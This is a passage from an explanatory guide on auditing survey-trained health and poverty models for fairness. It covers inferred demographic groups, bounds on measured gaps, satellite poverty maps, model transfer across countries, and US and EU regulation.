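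The problem is worse when the attribute is rare. Suppose 4% of adults are gay or bisexual, and a method correctly classified 90% of them and 90% of straight people. Among 1,000 adults, it would correctly label 36 as gay or bisexual and wrongly give 96 straight people the same label, so only 27% of the people with that label would be gay or bisexual. Bogen calls attempts to guess such unobservable characteristics "highly problematic", even when the intentions are good.

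### How wrong guesses shrink a gap

Suppose a clinic's model selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B for a diabetes test. An auditor guesses each patient's group. Of the patients assigned to A, 70% belong to it, and of those assigned to B, 90% do. If the errors are unrelated to selection, the auditor will measure these rates:

- Assigned to A: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 20% = 27%
- Assigned to B: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30% = 21%

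The measured gap is 6 points instead of 10, because each assigned group contains members of the other. Chasalow and colleagues derive the general rule:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − e_A − e_B)

where e_A and e_B are the shares of each assigned group that don't belong there, here 0.3 and 0.1. An auditor who knows both shares can recover the true gap by dividing 6 by 0.6. With the imagined guesses about sexual orientation, the measured gap would be only about 27% of the true one.

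The rule fails if the errors are related to selection. In the table below, group A has 1,000 patients and group B has 3,000. In every case, the clinic selects 30% of A and 20% of B, and the auditor misclassifies the same number of patients. Only the selection rates of the misclassified patients, and therefore of the correctly classified ones, change.

| | Errors unrelated to selection | Errors widen the gap | Errors reverse the gap |
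|---|---|---|---|
| 700 in A, assigned to A | 30% selected | 36% | 24% |
| 300 in A, assigned to B | 30% | 16% | 44% |
| 300 in B, assigned to A | 20% | 29% | 11% |
| 2,700 in B, assigned to B | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Measured rates, A and B | 27% and 21% | 33.9% and 18.7% | 20.1% and 23.3% |
| Measured gap | 6 points | 15.2 points | −3.2 points |

If the auditor guesses groups from addresses, the gap could widen when the model selects more people in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to A, or reverse when it selects fewer people there. The same problem arises if the auditor infers groups from survey answers that the health model also uses. For example, if both use bicycle ownership, the auditor's wrong guesses about the household head's sex will be related to the model's predictions.

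### Measured distortions

Xin and colleagues tested inferred race on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for people of the same age and sex in the same postcode, and used BIFSG to infer each voter's most likely racial group. They then estimated how many more dollars a month each minority group paid than white voters.

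| Group | Stated race | Effect of mixing groups alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

For the middle column, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for their stated race, so that misclassification could only mix the groups' averages. Every estimated gap was then smaller than the true one. With the actual premiums, the estimated gap for black voters was larger than the true one, and it was still about 30% too large after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment.

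BIFSG made larger errors in places where one group predominated, and its errors were still related to premiums after allowing for this. The study design probably exaggerates this relationship, because the premiums varied only by postcode, age and sex, and BIFSG also uses location. A health outcome that varies between neighbours would be less closely related to the errors.

Xin and colleagues prove that misclassification reduces the variation between groups if equal numbers of people move in each direction. The numbers in their data were unequal, with 140,072 black voters classified as white and 82,036 white voters as black. The result still holds if the errors are unrelated to the outcome, because averaging people within assigned groups can never increase the variation between those groups. Survey data often violate this condition because region and language, which can indicate ethnicity,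 are also associated with disease.

Marriage is another source of related errors. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used records of more than 38 million voters in six US states. BIFSG classified 64.8% of Asian men correctly but only 55.2% of Asian women, many of whom took the surname of a husband of another race. Asian women with white husbands also vote differently from other Asian women. As a result, BIRDiE, a leading correction method, estimated the gender gap in party support among Asian voters at 9.4 points, when the true gap was 5.2.

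Dasanaike gives a formula for how much such surnames distort an average for a group's women when each woman's probability serves as her weight:

bias = m(1 − m)(a₀ − a₁) / [m × a₁ + (1 − m) × a₀] × d

Here m is the share of the women who have a husband's surname from another group, a₁ is their average probability of belonging to their own group, and a₀ is that average for the other women. The difference d is the other women's average outcome minus that of the women with such surnames. With m = 0.13, a₁ = 0.15, a₀ = 0.6 and d = 10 points, the bias is about 0.9 points. The formula leaves out women of other groups whom the method wrongly includes, and BIRDiE's actual error was about three times the formula's estimate.

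Leaving out shared surnames where no maiden name was available reduced BIRDiE's error in the party gap from 4.2 points to 1.2, but made another estimate worse for black voters. In Lebanon, women keep their surname but move to their husband's place of registration, so location is the misleading clue for women who marry into another sect. So an auditor can't assume that a correction from one country will work in another.

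### Checking the guesses with a few true answers

Instead of assigning each person to one group, an auditor can keep the probabilities. Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, combine them with true answers from a small subsample. They calculate two estimates of the gap. The weighted estimate counts a person with a 70% probability of belonging to A as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. The linear estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the outcomes and the probabilities. In a large sample,

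weighted = true gap − average covariance(outcome, membership | probability) / variance(membership)

linear = true gap + average covariance(outcome, probability | membership) / variance(probability)

The first covariance is positive if actual members of A tend to have higher outcomes than other people with the same probability of belonging to A. The second is positive if, within each actual group, people with a higher probability of belonging to A tend to have higher outcomes. If both covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The auditor can use the subsample to check the signs.

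In the table of invented selection rates, the probability of belonging to A is 70% for everyone assigned to A and 10% for everyone assigned to B. When the errors widen the gap, both covariances are positive, and the true gap of 10 points lies between the estimates of 9.1 and 25.3. When the errors reverse the gap, the covariances have opposite signs. The estimates are then −1.9 and −5.3 points, both badly wrong, and the auditor would have no warning of this without the subsample.

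In tests on voting and criminal justice data, the bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods. A survey agency could meet the conditions by asking a random subsample about the attribute, but if only volunteers answer, their covariances may differ from everyone else's. The agency also has to allow for clustering and survey weights, because an estimated covariance near zero could have the wrong sign by chance.

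### A guarantee about calibration

*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* offers a guarantee that holds even if the errors are related to the outcome. Let f be the predicted risk, y the outcome label, and g equal 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. A model is multiaccurate to within α if

|average of g × (f − y)| ≤ α

for every group of interest, including overlapping ones such as women, black people and black women. Multicalibration applies the same idea at each level of predicted risk and averages the absolute errors, so overestimates at one level can't cancel underestimates at another.

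Suppose an auditor has only guessed groups, and the guess is wrong for a share e of the population. For both measures, the true group's error is then at most

error for the guessed group + the smaller of e and √(e × MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between f and y. In an experiment with Californian census data, the researchers withheld race from a decision tree that predicted income. The bound on its multicalibration error was 0.21. They then repeatedly found the guessed group and predicted risk with the largest error and replaced that prediction with the observed rate, which reduced the bound to 0.13. For a model that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, the same procedure reduced the bound from 0.42 to 0.13.

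These bounds are weak for minorities because they average the error over the whole population. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the model predicts a 100% risk for all its members when none are ill, this adds only 0.05 to the average error. A bound of 0.13 therefore guarantees nothing about any group smaller than 13% of the population. An auditor should divide the bound by the group's share of the population. For a group of 5%, even a bound of 0.03 allows predictions to be wrong by 60 percentage points on average.

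The guarantee also requires the auditor to know e for the population under audit. NHANES could provide it for US adults if the guesses use only inputs that NHANES records, but the figure might not hold for a single clinic's patients. Because a survey only estimates e, the auditor should use the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval. If no source records the attribute, nobody can calculate e.

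### Bounds from two incomplete datasets

Sometimes one dataset has the model's decisions, another has the protected attribute, and the two share only some variables. Suppose half of a population lives in the north and half in the south. A clinic's records show that its model flags 30% of northerners and 10% of southerners. A census shows that group A makes up 95% of the north and 5% of the south.

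In the north, at most 5 of every 100 people are outside group A, so at least 25 of the 30 flagged people belong to it. In the south, at most 5 of the 10 flagged people do. The model therefore flags between 25% and 35% of group A and between 5% and 15% of everyone else, a gap of between 10 and 30 percentage points. The auditor has shown, without guessing anyone's group, that the model flags group A more often.

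The range is much wider if the groups are more evenly mixed across the regions. If A made up 40% of the north and 20% of the south, the gap could be anywhere from −29 to +67 points. An auditor could get a single figure of about 5 points by assuming that the model flags both groups equally often within each region, but that assumption rules out unequal treatment within a region, which is often what the auditor wants to find.

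In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) automate the calculation for three yes-or-no variables, two of them model inputs and the third a protected attribute. These variables have eight possible combinations, and the two datasets fix all but two of the eight probabilities. The researchers try up to 10,000 values for those two probabilities, calculate the gap for each valid result, and report the lowest and highest gaps.

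In 25,000 simulated audits, the range of possible gaps always contained the true gap but was 57 percentage points wide on average. The average of the possible gaps was nearly unbiased across the simulations, although its error in a single audit was typically about 15 points. The method was more informative on the Adult census data, where every possible ratio of women's to men's selection rates was below the 80% threshold.

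The method assumes that people with the same value of the shared variable have the same mix of other inputs in both datasets. This is plausible for a household survey and a census from about the same year, but less so for a survey and a clinic, because patients are usually sicker than their neighbours. Survey percentages also have sampling error, which widens the range. Ramineni and colleagues bound only selection rates. Their procedure also can't handle a model with 50 inputs, because the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no variable. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows how to calculate the tightest bounds that such data allow.

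### Is it right to guess people's groups for an audit?

An auditor who infers race decides what group people belong to without asking them, which is something the audit may be meant to detect. The inference misrepresents people when it is wrong, and can reveal what they chose not to disclose when it is correct. Bogen adds that even a careful audit can set a precedent for less scrupulous organisations. People can rarely opt out, partly because the results would be biased if some groups opted out more than others.

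Defenders of inferring race for audits reply that an audit needs only group totals, whereas the worst harm comes from acting on a guess about one person. According to Bogen, health organisations often use inferred race for population statistics but discourage its use for individual patients. Refusing to infer race also does harm if it leaves unequal treatment undetected.

Researchers and companies have proposed several safeguards:

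- Produce only totals. Meta adapted BISG so that it does not store a prediction for each user.
- Keep inferred data away from the people who make decisions about patients, and delete it after the audit.
- Let a trusted third party hold the demographic data. Xin and colleagues suggest this as a more reliable alternative to inference.
- Involve the affected communities in deciding whether and how to run the audit.
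- Compare places instead of people. An auditor can report that a model misses more cases in mostly black postcodes without labelling any resident as black, although this leaves out black patients who live elsewhere.

These measures limit misuse, but most don't provide consent. Adding random noise to the totals protects privacy further, but it obscures small groups the most.

In the US, inferring people's race to compute group totals seems defensible if asking them and linking to other records have both failed, and if a self-reported sample is available to check the errors. Without that check, an audit could invade people's privacy and still report no gap where a large one exists. Where exposure of the attribute could lead to prison or violence, the auditor should report bounds on the gap or leave the question unanswered, because even an audit that publishes only totals requires someone to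 build a tool that identifies people.

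## Using a survey-trained model outside the survey

A model that passes every test on held-back survey records can still fail when a clinic or ministry uses it. This is because the test records come from the same survey as the training data, with the same questions, year and mix of people.

### What changes between survey and use

- **People.** A clinic's patients are usually sicker than their neighbours. Some may live in nursing homes, which NHANES leaves out.
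- **Date.** Incomes, treatments and possessions change after a survey, and in some countries the latest DHS is already several years old.
- **Questions.** A survey interviewer asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes, while a clinic form may just have a box marked "diabetes". An empty box may mean "no" on the form and "not asked" in the survey. A clinic may have no equivalent of the DHS wealth index, which ranks households only against others in the same survey.
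- **Prevalence.** The disease may be more or less common than it was among respondents.
- **Proxies.** An answer that was more common in one group during the survey may be more common in another group elsewhere.

A change in prevalence needs a correction only in some cases. If patients are older than the survey's respondents and age is an input, the model already gives them higher risks. But the disease may be more common although ill people give the same answers as ill respondents did, and healthy people the same as healthy respondents. The model then underestimates everyone's risk, and the developer can correct it with

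new odds = old odds × local odds of disease / survey odds of disease

If prevalence was 12% in the survey and is 24% at the clinic, the odds rise from 0.136 to 0.316, a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the predicted odds by 2.3 raises a predicted risk of 15% to 29%. If the difference in prevalence comes from age and the model already uses age, this correction would count age twice.

### How a proxy misleads in another country

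In the 2014 Ghana DHS, women headed about 41% of the households without a bicycle and 13% of those with one. Suppose, as before, that the risk of an illness is 20% in female-headed households and 10% in male-headed ones. A model that receives only the bicycle answer learns the predictions in the table below.

A ministry then uses the model in an invented second country, where the two risks are the same but women own most of the bicycles. Half of all households there have a bicycle.

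| | Female head, Ghana | Model's prediction | Female head, second country | Actual risk, second country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bicycle | 41% | 14.1% | 20% | 12% |
| Bicycle | 13% | 11.3% | 60% | 16% |

The model now ranks female-headed and male-headed households in the wrong order. It predicts an average risk of 12.0% for female-headed households, whose actual risk is 20%, and 13.2% for male-headed households, whose actual risk is 10%. A check of the overall average would barely detect the problem, because the model predicts 12.7% for the whole country and the true figure is 14%.

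The same thing could happen within Ghana between two survey rounds, for example if a charity gave bicycles to widows. More often, a proxy weakens as nearly everyone comes to own the item.

An aware model would correctly predict risks of 20% and 10% in both countries, because it wouldn't use bicycle ownership as a proxy for who heads the household. Removing a protected attribute can therefore make a model less reliable in new places. The aware model would still fail if the risks themselves differed between the countries.

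### Checks before use

1. Hold out a whole country, region or survey round instead of scattered clusters. In Osung's Nigerian study, boosted trees did much worse on unseen regions than on unseen clusters.
2. Train a model to tell local records from survey records. An AUC near 0.5 means that the inputs look alike. If the AUC is high, the most informative columns show what has changed.
3. Ask some local people both the survey's questions and the clinic's, and compare the answers.
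4. Compare how strongly each suspected proxy indicates the group in the two places. In the example above, this check would reveal the reversal immediately.
5. Measure the outcome in a random sample of local people, including people the model would not flag, and compare predicted with actual risk in each group.

The fifth check is the most informative and the most expensive. Measuring a prevalence of about 14% to within 4 percentage points requires about 290 people per group in a simple random sample, or about 580 in a sample with a design effect of 2.

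### Checks after use begins

Clinics usually test only the people a model flags, so they don't find out how many ill people it misses. They can estimate this by also testing a random sample of the rest. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 150 of those flagged are ill. The clinic tests one in 50 of the remaining 9,000, or 180 people, and finds nine who are ill. Each stands for 50 patients, as with a survey weight, so the model has missed about 450 cases and its estimated sensitivity is 150 / 600, or 25%. Because the estimate of missed cases rests on only nine people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 42%. Estimates for single groups would need far more tests.

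The clinic should also track the share of each group the model flags and the share of answers left blank. A sudden jump may only mean someone changed the form. Successful treatment makes later checks harder, because a patient who avoids a heart attack thanks to the model will look like a false alarm.

### Satellite poverty maps in towns and the countryside

Poverty maps are among the most common uses of survey-trained models outside the survey. Developers train a model to predict wealth from satellite images of surveyed places, then apply it to places no interviewer visited. Governments have used such maps to direct social assistance in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

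In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) tested satellite-based poverty mapping in ten countries. They used DHS data for Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, and other surveys for India, Mexico and the US. In each country, they trained a simple regression on 75% of areas and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different random splits. Place of residence is not a protected attribute in most laws, but it often correlates with race, religion and age.

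The main measure was the rank correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, which is 1 if the model puts every area in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries, from 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas, and from 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas. In every country, the correlation was substantially lower within urban areas, rural areas or both than across the country as a whole.

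The models seem to get much of their accuracy from distinguishing urban from rural areas. In Honduras, the wealth model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.82 with wealth, while scores from a model that predicted only whether an area was urban had a rank correlation of 0.75 with wealth.

### How the errors changed simulated aid

Aiken and colleagues then simulated a programme that gives aid to the poorest fifth of areas. They compared the rural share of the areas chosen using surveyed wealth with that of the areas chosen using the satellite predictions.

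| Country | Rural share, surveyed wealth | Rural share, satellite predictions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| US | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |
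| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |

Small differences matter more to the smaller group. In the Philippines, the urban share of aid fell from 9.7% to 6.4%, so about a third of the places due to urban areas went to rural ones.

A programme can also get the shares nearly right and still choose the wrong areas. Nationwide, the simulated programmes reached only 54–71% of the poorest fifth. They reached 46–65% when they targeted the poorest fifth of urban areas alone, and 38–73% when they did the same for rural areas.

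The satellite model makes two kinds of error, which shift aid in opposite directions. Its predictions vary less than real wealth, so it overestimates the wealth of poor rural areas, and they lose aid. It also treats buildings and roads as signs of wealth, so it misses poor people in cities. Aiken and colleagues compared the model's results with those from surveyed wealth plus random noise as large as the model's error. In the Philippines and the US, the noise shifted aid towards cities but the model shifted it towards the countryside, so general inaccuracy can't explain the model's result in those two countries.

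Average errors can mislead about who will get aid, because that depends only on the ranking near the cut-off. In Nigeria, the model on average ranked rural areas as slightly poorer than they were, yet those areas received too little aid.

The researchers tried two corrections. The first shifts the predictions so that the urban and rural averages match those in the training data. It often helped, but it increased rural aid everywhere, which made the errors worse in the Philippines and the US and created a new one in Mexico. The second sets separate cut-offs for urban and rural areas, and it brought the shares close to the correct ones in all ten countries. Both corrections need reliable records of which areas are urban. When the researchers guessed this from the satellite images instead, neither helped much.

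Because each model was trained and tested in one country, the study doesn't measure how well a map transfers to another. The random splits may also overstate how well the models would perform in regions without a survey.

### Newer maps

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) reports a similar gap in Sri Lanka, where it combines satellite data with mobile phone records to rank districts and villages. The rank correlation was 0.756 within rural areas and 0.516 within urban ones. All 1,925 of the areas that its asset index classed as poorest were rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty to learn from. The paper warns that this does not mean cities have no poor people. The index misses urban poverty, so a better model would not solve the problem.

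The fullest version combined phone records, satellite measurements and features that a neural network extracted from images. It identified 86% of the 25 poorest districts using a random forest, compared with 69% for the satellite measurements alone. For the 100 poorest villages, the figures were 55% and 44%. The paper has no separate test of the neural network's features, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the phone records.

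Errors can also come from a model's inputs. In *Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery*, Zhang and Chunara (2024) studied models that label forests, roads and buildings in images from China and Slovenia. The models recognised straight, paved roads better than winding, sandy ones. A wealth model that counts roads could therefore undercount them in the countryside. Zhang and Chunara's training method discourages the model from using features that distinguish town from countryside. It narrowed the gap without lowering overall accuracy.

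### Displaced cluster locations

To protect respondents, the DHS moves each cluster's published location by a random distance of up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside, or up to 10 km for one rural cluster in a hundred. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) gives the rural limit as 10 km.

Developers can use images large enough to include a cluster's true location. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) uses 6 km by 6 km squares for 42,993 clusters in 34 African countries. A square this size, centred on the published point, always includes the true location of an urban cluster. It misses about a third of rural clusters if the distance between their published and true locations is equally likely to be anything up to 5 km. Larger squares would miss fewer but would include more land where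 no respondents live.

In a city, a slum and a rich suburb can be less than 2 km apart, so a model may learn to associate the suburb's large roofs with the slum's poverty. This could explain part of the low accuracy within cities, but not all of it, since Aiken and colleagues also found weaker results within urban or rural areas in non-DHS data from India, Mexico and the US.

Displacement also weakens the patterns that a model learns. In a simple regression with one input,

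learned slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the input at the true locations and E is the variance of the error that displacement adds. Suppose wealth rises by one point for each unit of night-time brightness. If V is 16 and E is 9, the model learns a slope of 0.64. A ministry then enters a village's exact location, which is 10 units darker than average. The model predicts that the village is 6.4 points poorer than average, when it is really 10 points poorer. More clusters would not correct this, because the error affects all of them.

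The DHS could measure the inputs at the true locations and publish only the results. But someone could find a village by matching exact values of rainfall, brightness and travel time to a map, so the DHS would have to round them.

### The US rule on patient care decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the term covers anything a provider uses to support clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts. A risk score derived from NHANES would count even if nurses calculated it by hand.

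The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *45 CFR 92.210* (2024). It has three parts:

- Providers must not discriminate through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs "measure" one of these attributes.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

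The second and third duties clearly apply to aware models, which take race as an input, but may not apply to an unaware model that infers race from postcode and insurance, because neither input measures race. The general ban applies to both kinds of model, so a provider that checks only for a race column could overlook a discriminatory tool.

The rule, section 92.210, remains in force in December 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation to the extent that they covered gender identity. The *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), does not list 92.210 among the affected provisions, and HHS has promised to keep enforcing the rest of the regulation.

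Enforcement against race discrimination may still weaken. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI, an older civil rights law that covers race, colour and national origin. The department will now act under Title VI only against intentional discrimination, although it will consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from that law, so it is unclear how the department would treat a model that unintentionally harms people of one race.

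The July rule also removed a provision that let providers give special consideration to race to reach poorly served groups. A clinic that wants a lower threshold for one ethnic group should therefore get legal advice first.

### The EU AI Act and sensitive data

The EU's AI Act places the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose providers must look for bias and correct it. To do so, they may need data on ethnicity, health or sexual orientation. EU privacy law generally bars companies from using these "special categories" of data, which do not include sex or age.

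The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. Article 4a does not require these newly included organisations to look for bias. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

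Anyone relying on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse, and privacy protection is state of the art.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
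6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

Under the first condition, a developer that can find the bias by running the model on anonymised survey records can't legally justify collecting patients' ethnicity for the same purpose. The fourth condition makes it harder to have a trusted third party hold the group data, and the fifth makes it harder to repeat an audit every year.

The omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for public healthcare or setting health insurance prices, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that need outside approval. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. As Osborne Clarke's *AI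 Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act covers providers that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based, so it can apply to an American company's NHANES model.

### Models that fall outside these rules

| Use of a survey-trained model | US rule (92.210) | EU high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital chooses whom to test for diabetes | Yes, if it receives federal health funding | From August 2028, if the software is a medical device that needs outside approval |
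| A public agency decides who qualifies for healthcare | Only if the tool supports clinical decisions | From December 2027 |
| A ministry ranks districts for new clinics or aid | No | Generally no, because the model does not assess individuals |
| A university studies the causes of anaemia | No | No, if the model is solely for research |
| A clinic in Ghana uses a model trained on the DHS | No | No, unless the provider also sells it in the EU or its output is used there |

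Privacy and discrimination laws may still apply in each case. The research exemption also ends if someone starts using the model to treat patients.

Many models trained on DHS data are used for research or planning in countries where neither rule applies. A poverty map can be used to decide whether a whole town gets aid without triggering either set of duties. The funder or ministry then has to demand an audit itself.

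### What an audit report should state

Developers can't rely on the law when deciding what to publish. In the US, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing the requirement that health software provide AI "model cards", which are short descriptions of a model. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule kept most of the proposal's core aims but scaled back its approach.

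The example in this table is invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Survey and round | NHANES 2021–23, adults aged 20 and over |
| Weights | Used in the evaluation but not in training; intervals allow for clustering |
| Outcome label | Reported diagnosis, fasting glucose of at least 126 mg/dL or A1c of at least 6.5% |
| Attributes available | Sex, age and six ethnic categories; no separate figures for American Indians |
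| Proxy tests | Inputs predict Asian ethnicity with an AUC of 0.70; unaware and corrected predictions differ by more than 1 point for 8% of adults |
| Errors by group | Sensitivity of 76% for white adults (95% interval 71–81%) and 68% for Asian adults (55–81%) |
| Intended use | Choosing whom to offer a blood test; not for insurance or employment |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Predicted and actual risk differ by more than 3 points in any group, or the clinic changes an input question |

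The auditor should write "not tested" in the report for any group that is too small to test or that the survey did not record, because readers may take a blank as a sign that the model works equally well for everyone. The report should also list the models and fairness measures that the auditor tried and rejected, so that readers can allow for chance findings.

The developer should decide when the model would be withdrawn before it goes into use, while nobody depends on it. The report should state who can switch the model off, when it will next be checked and what staff will do without it. For a diabetes model, staff could go back to offering the test to everyone above a certain age.
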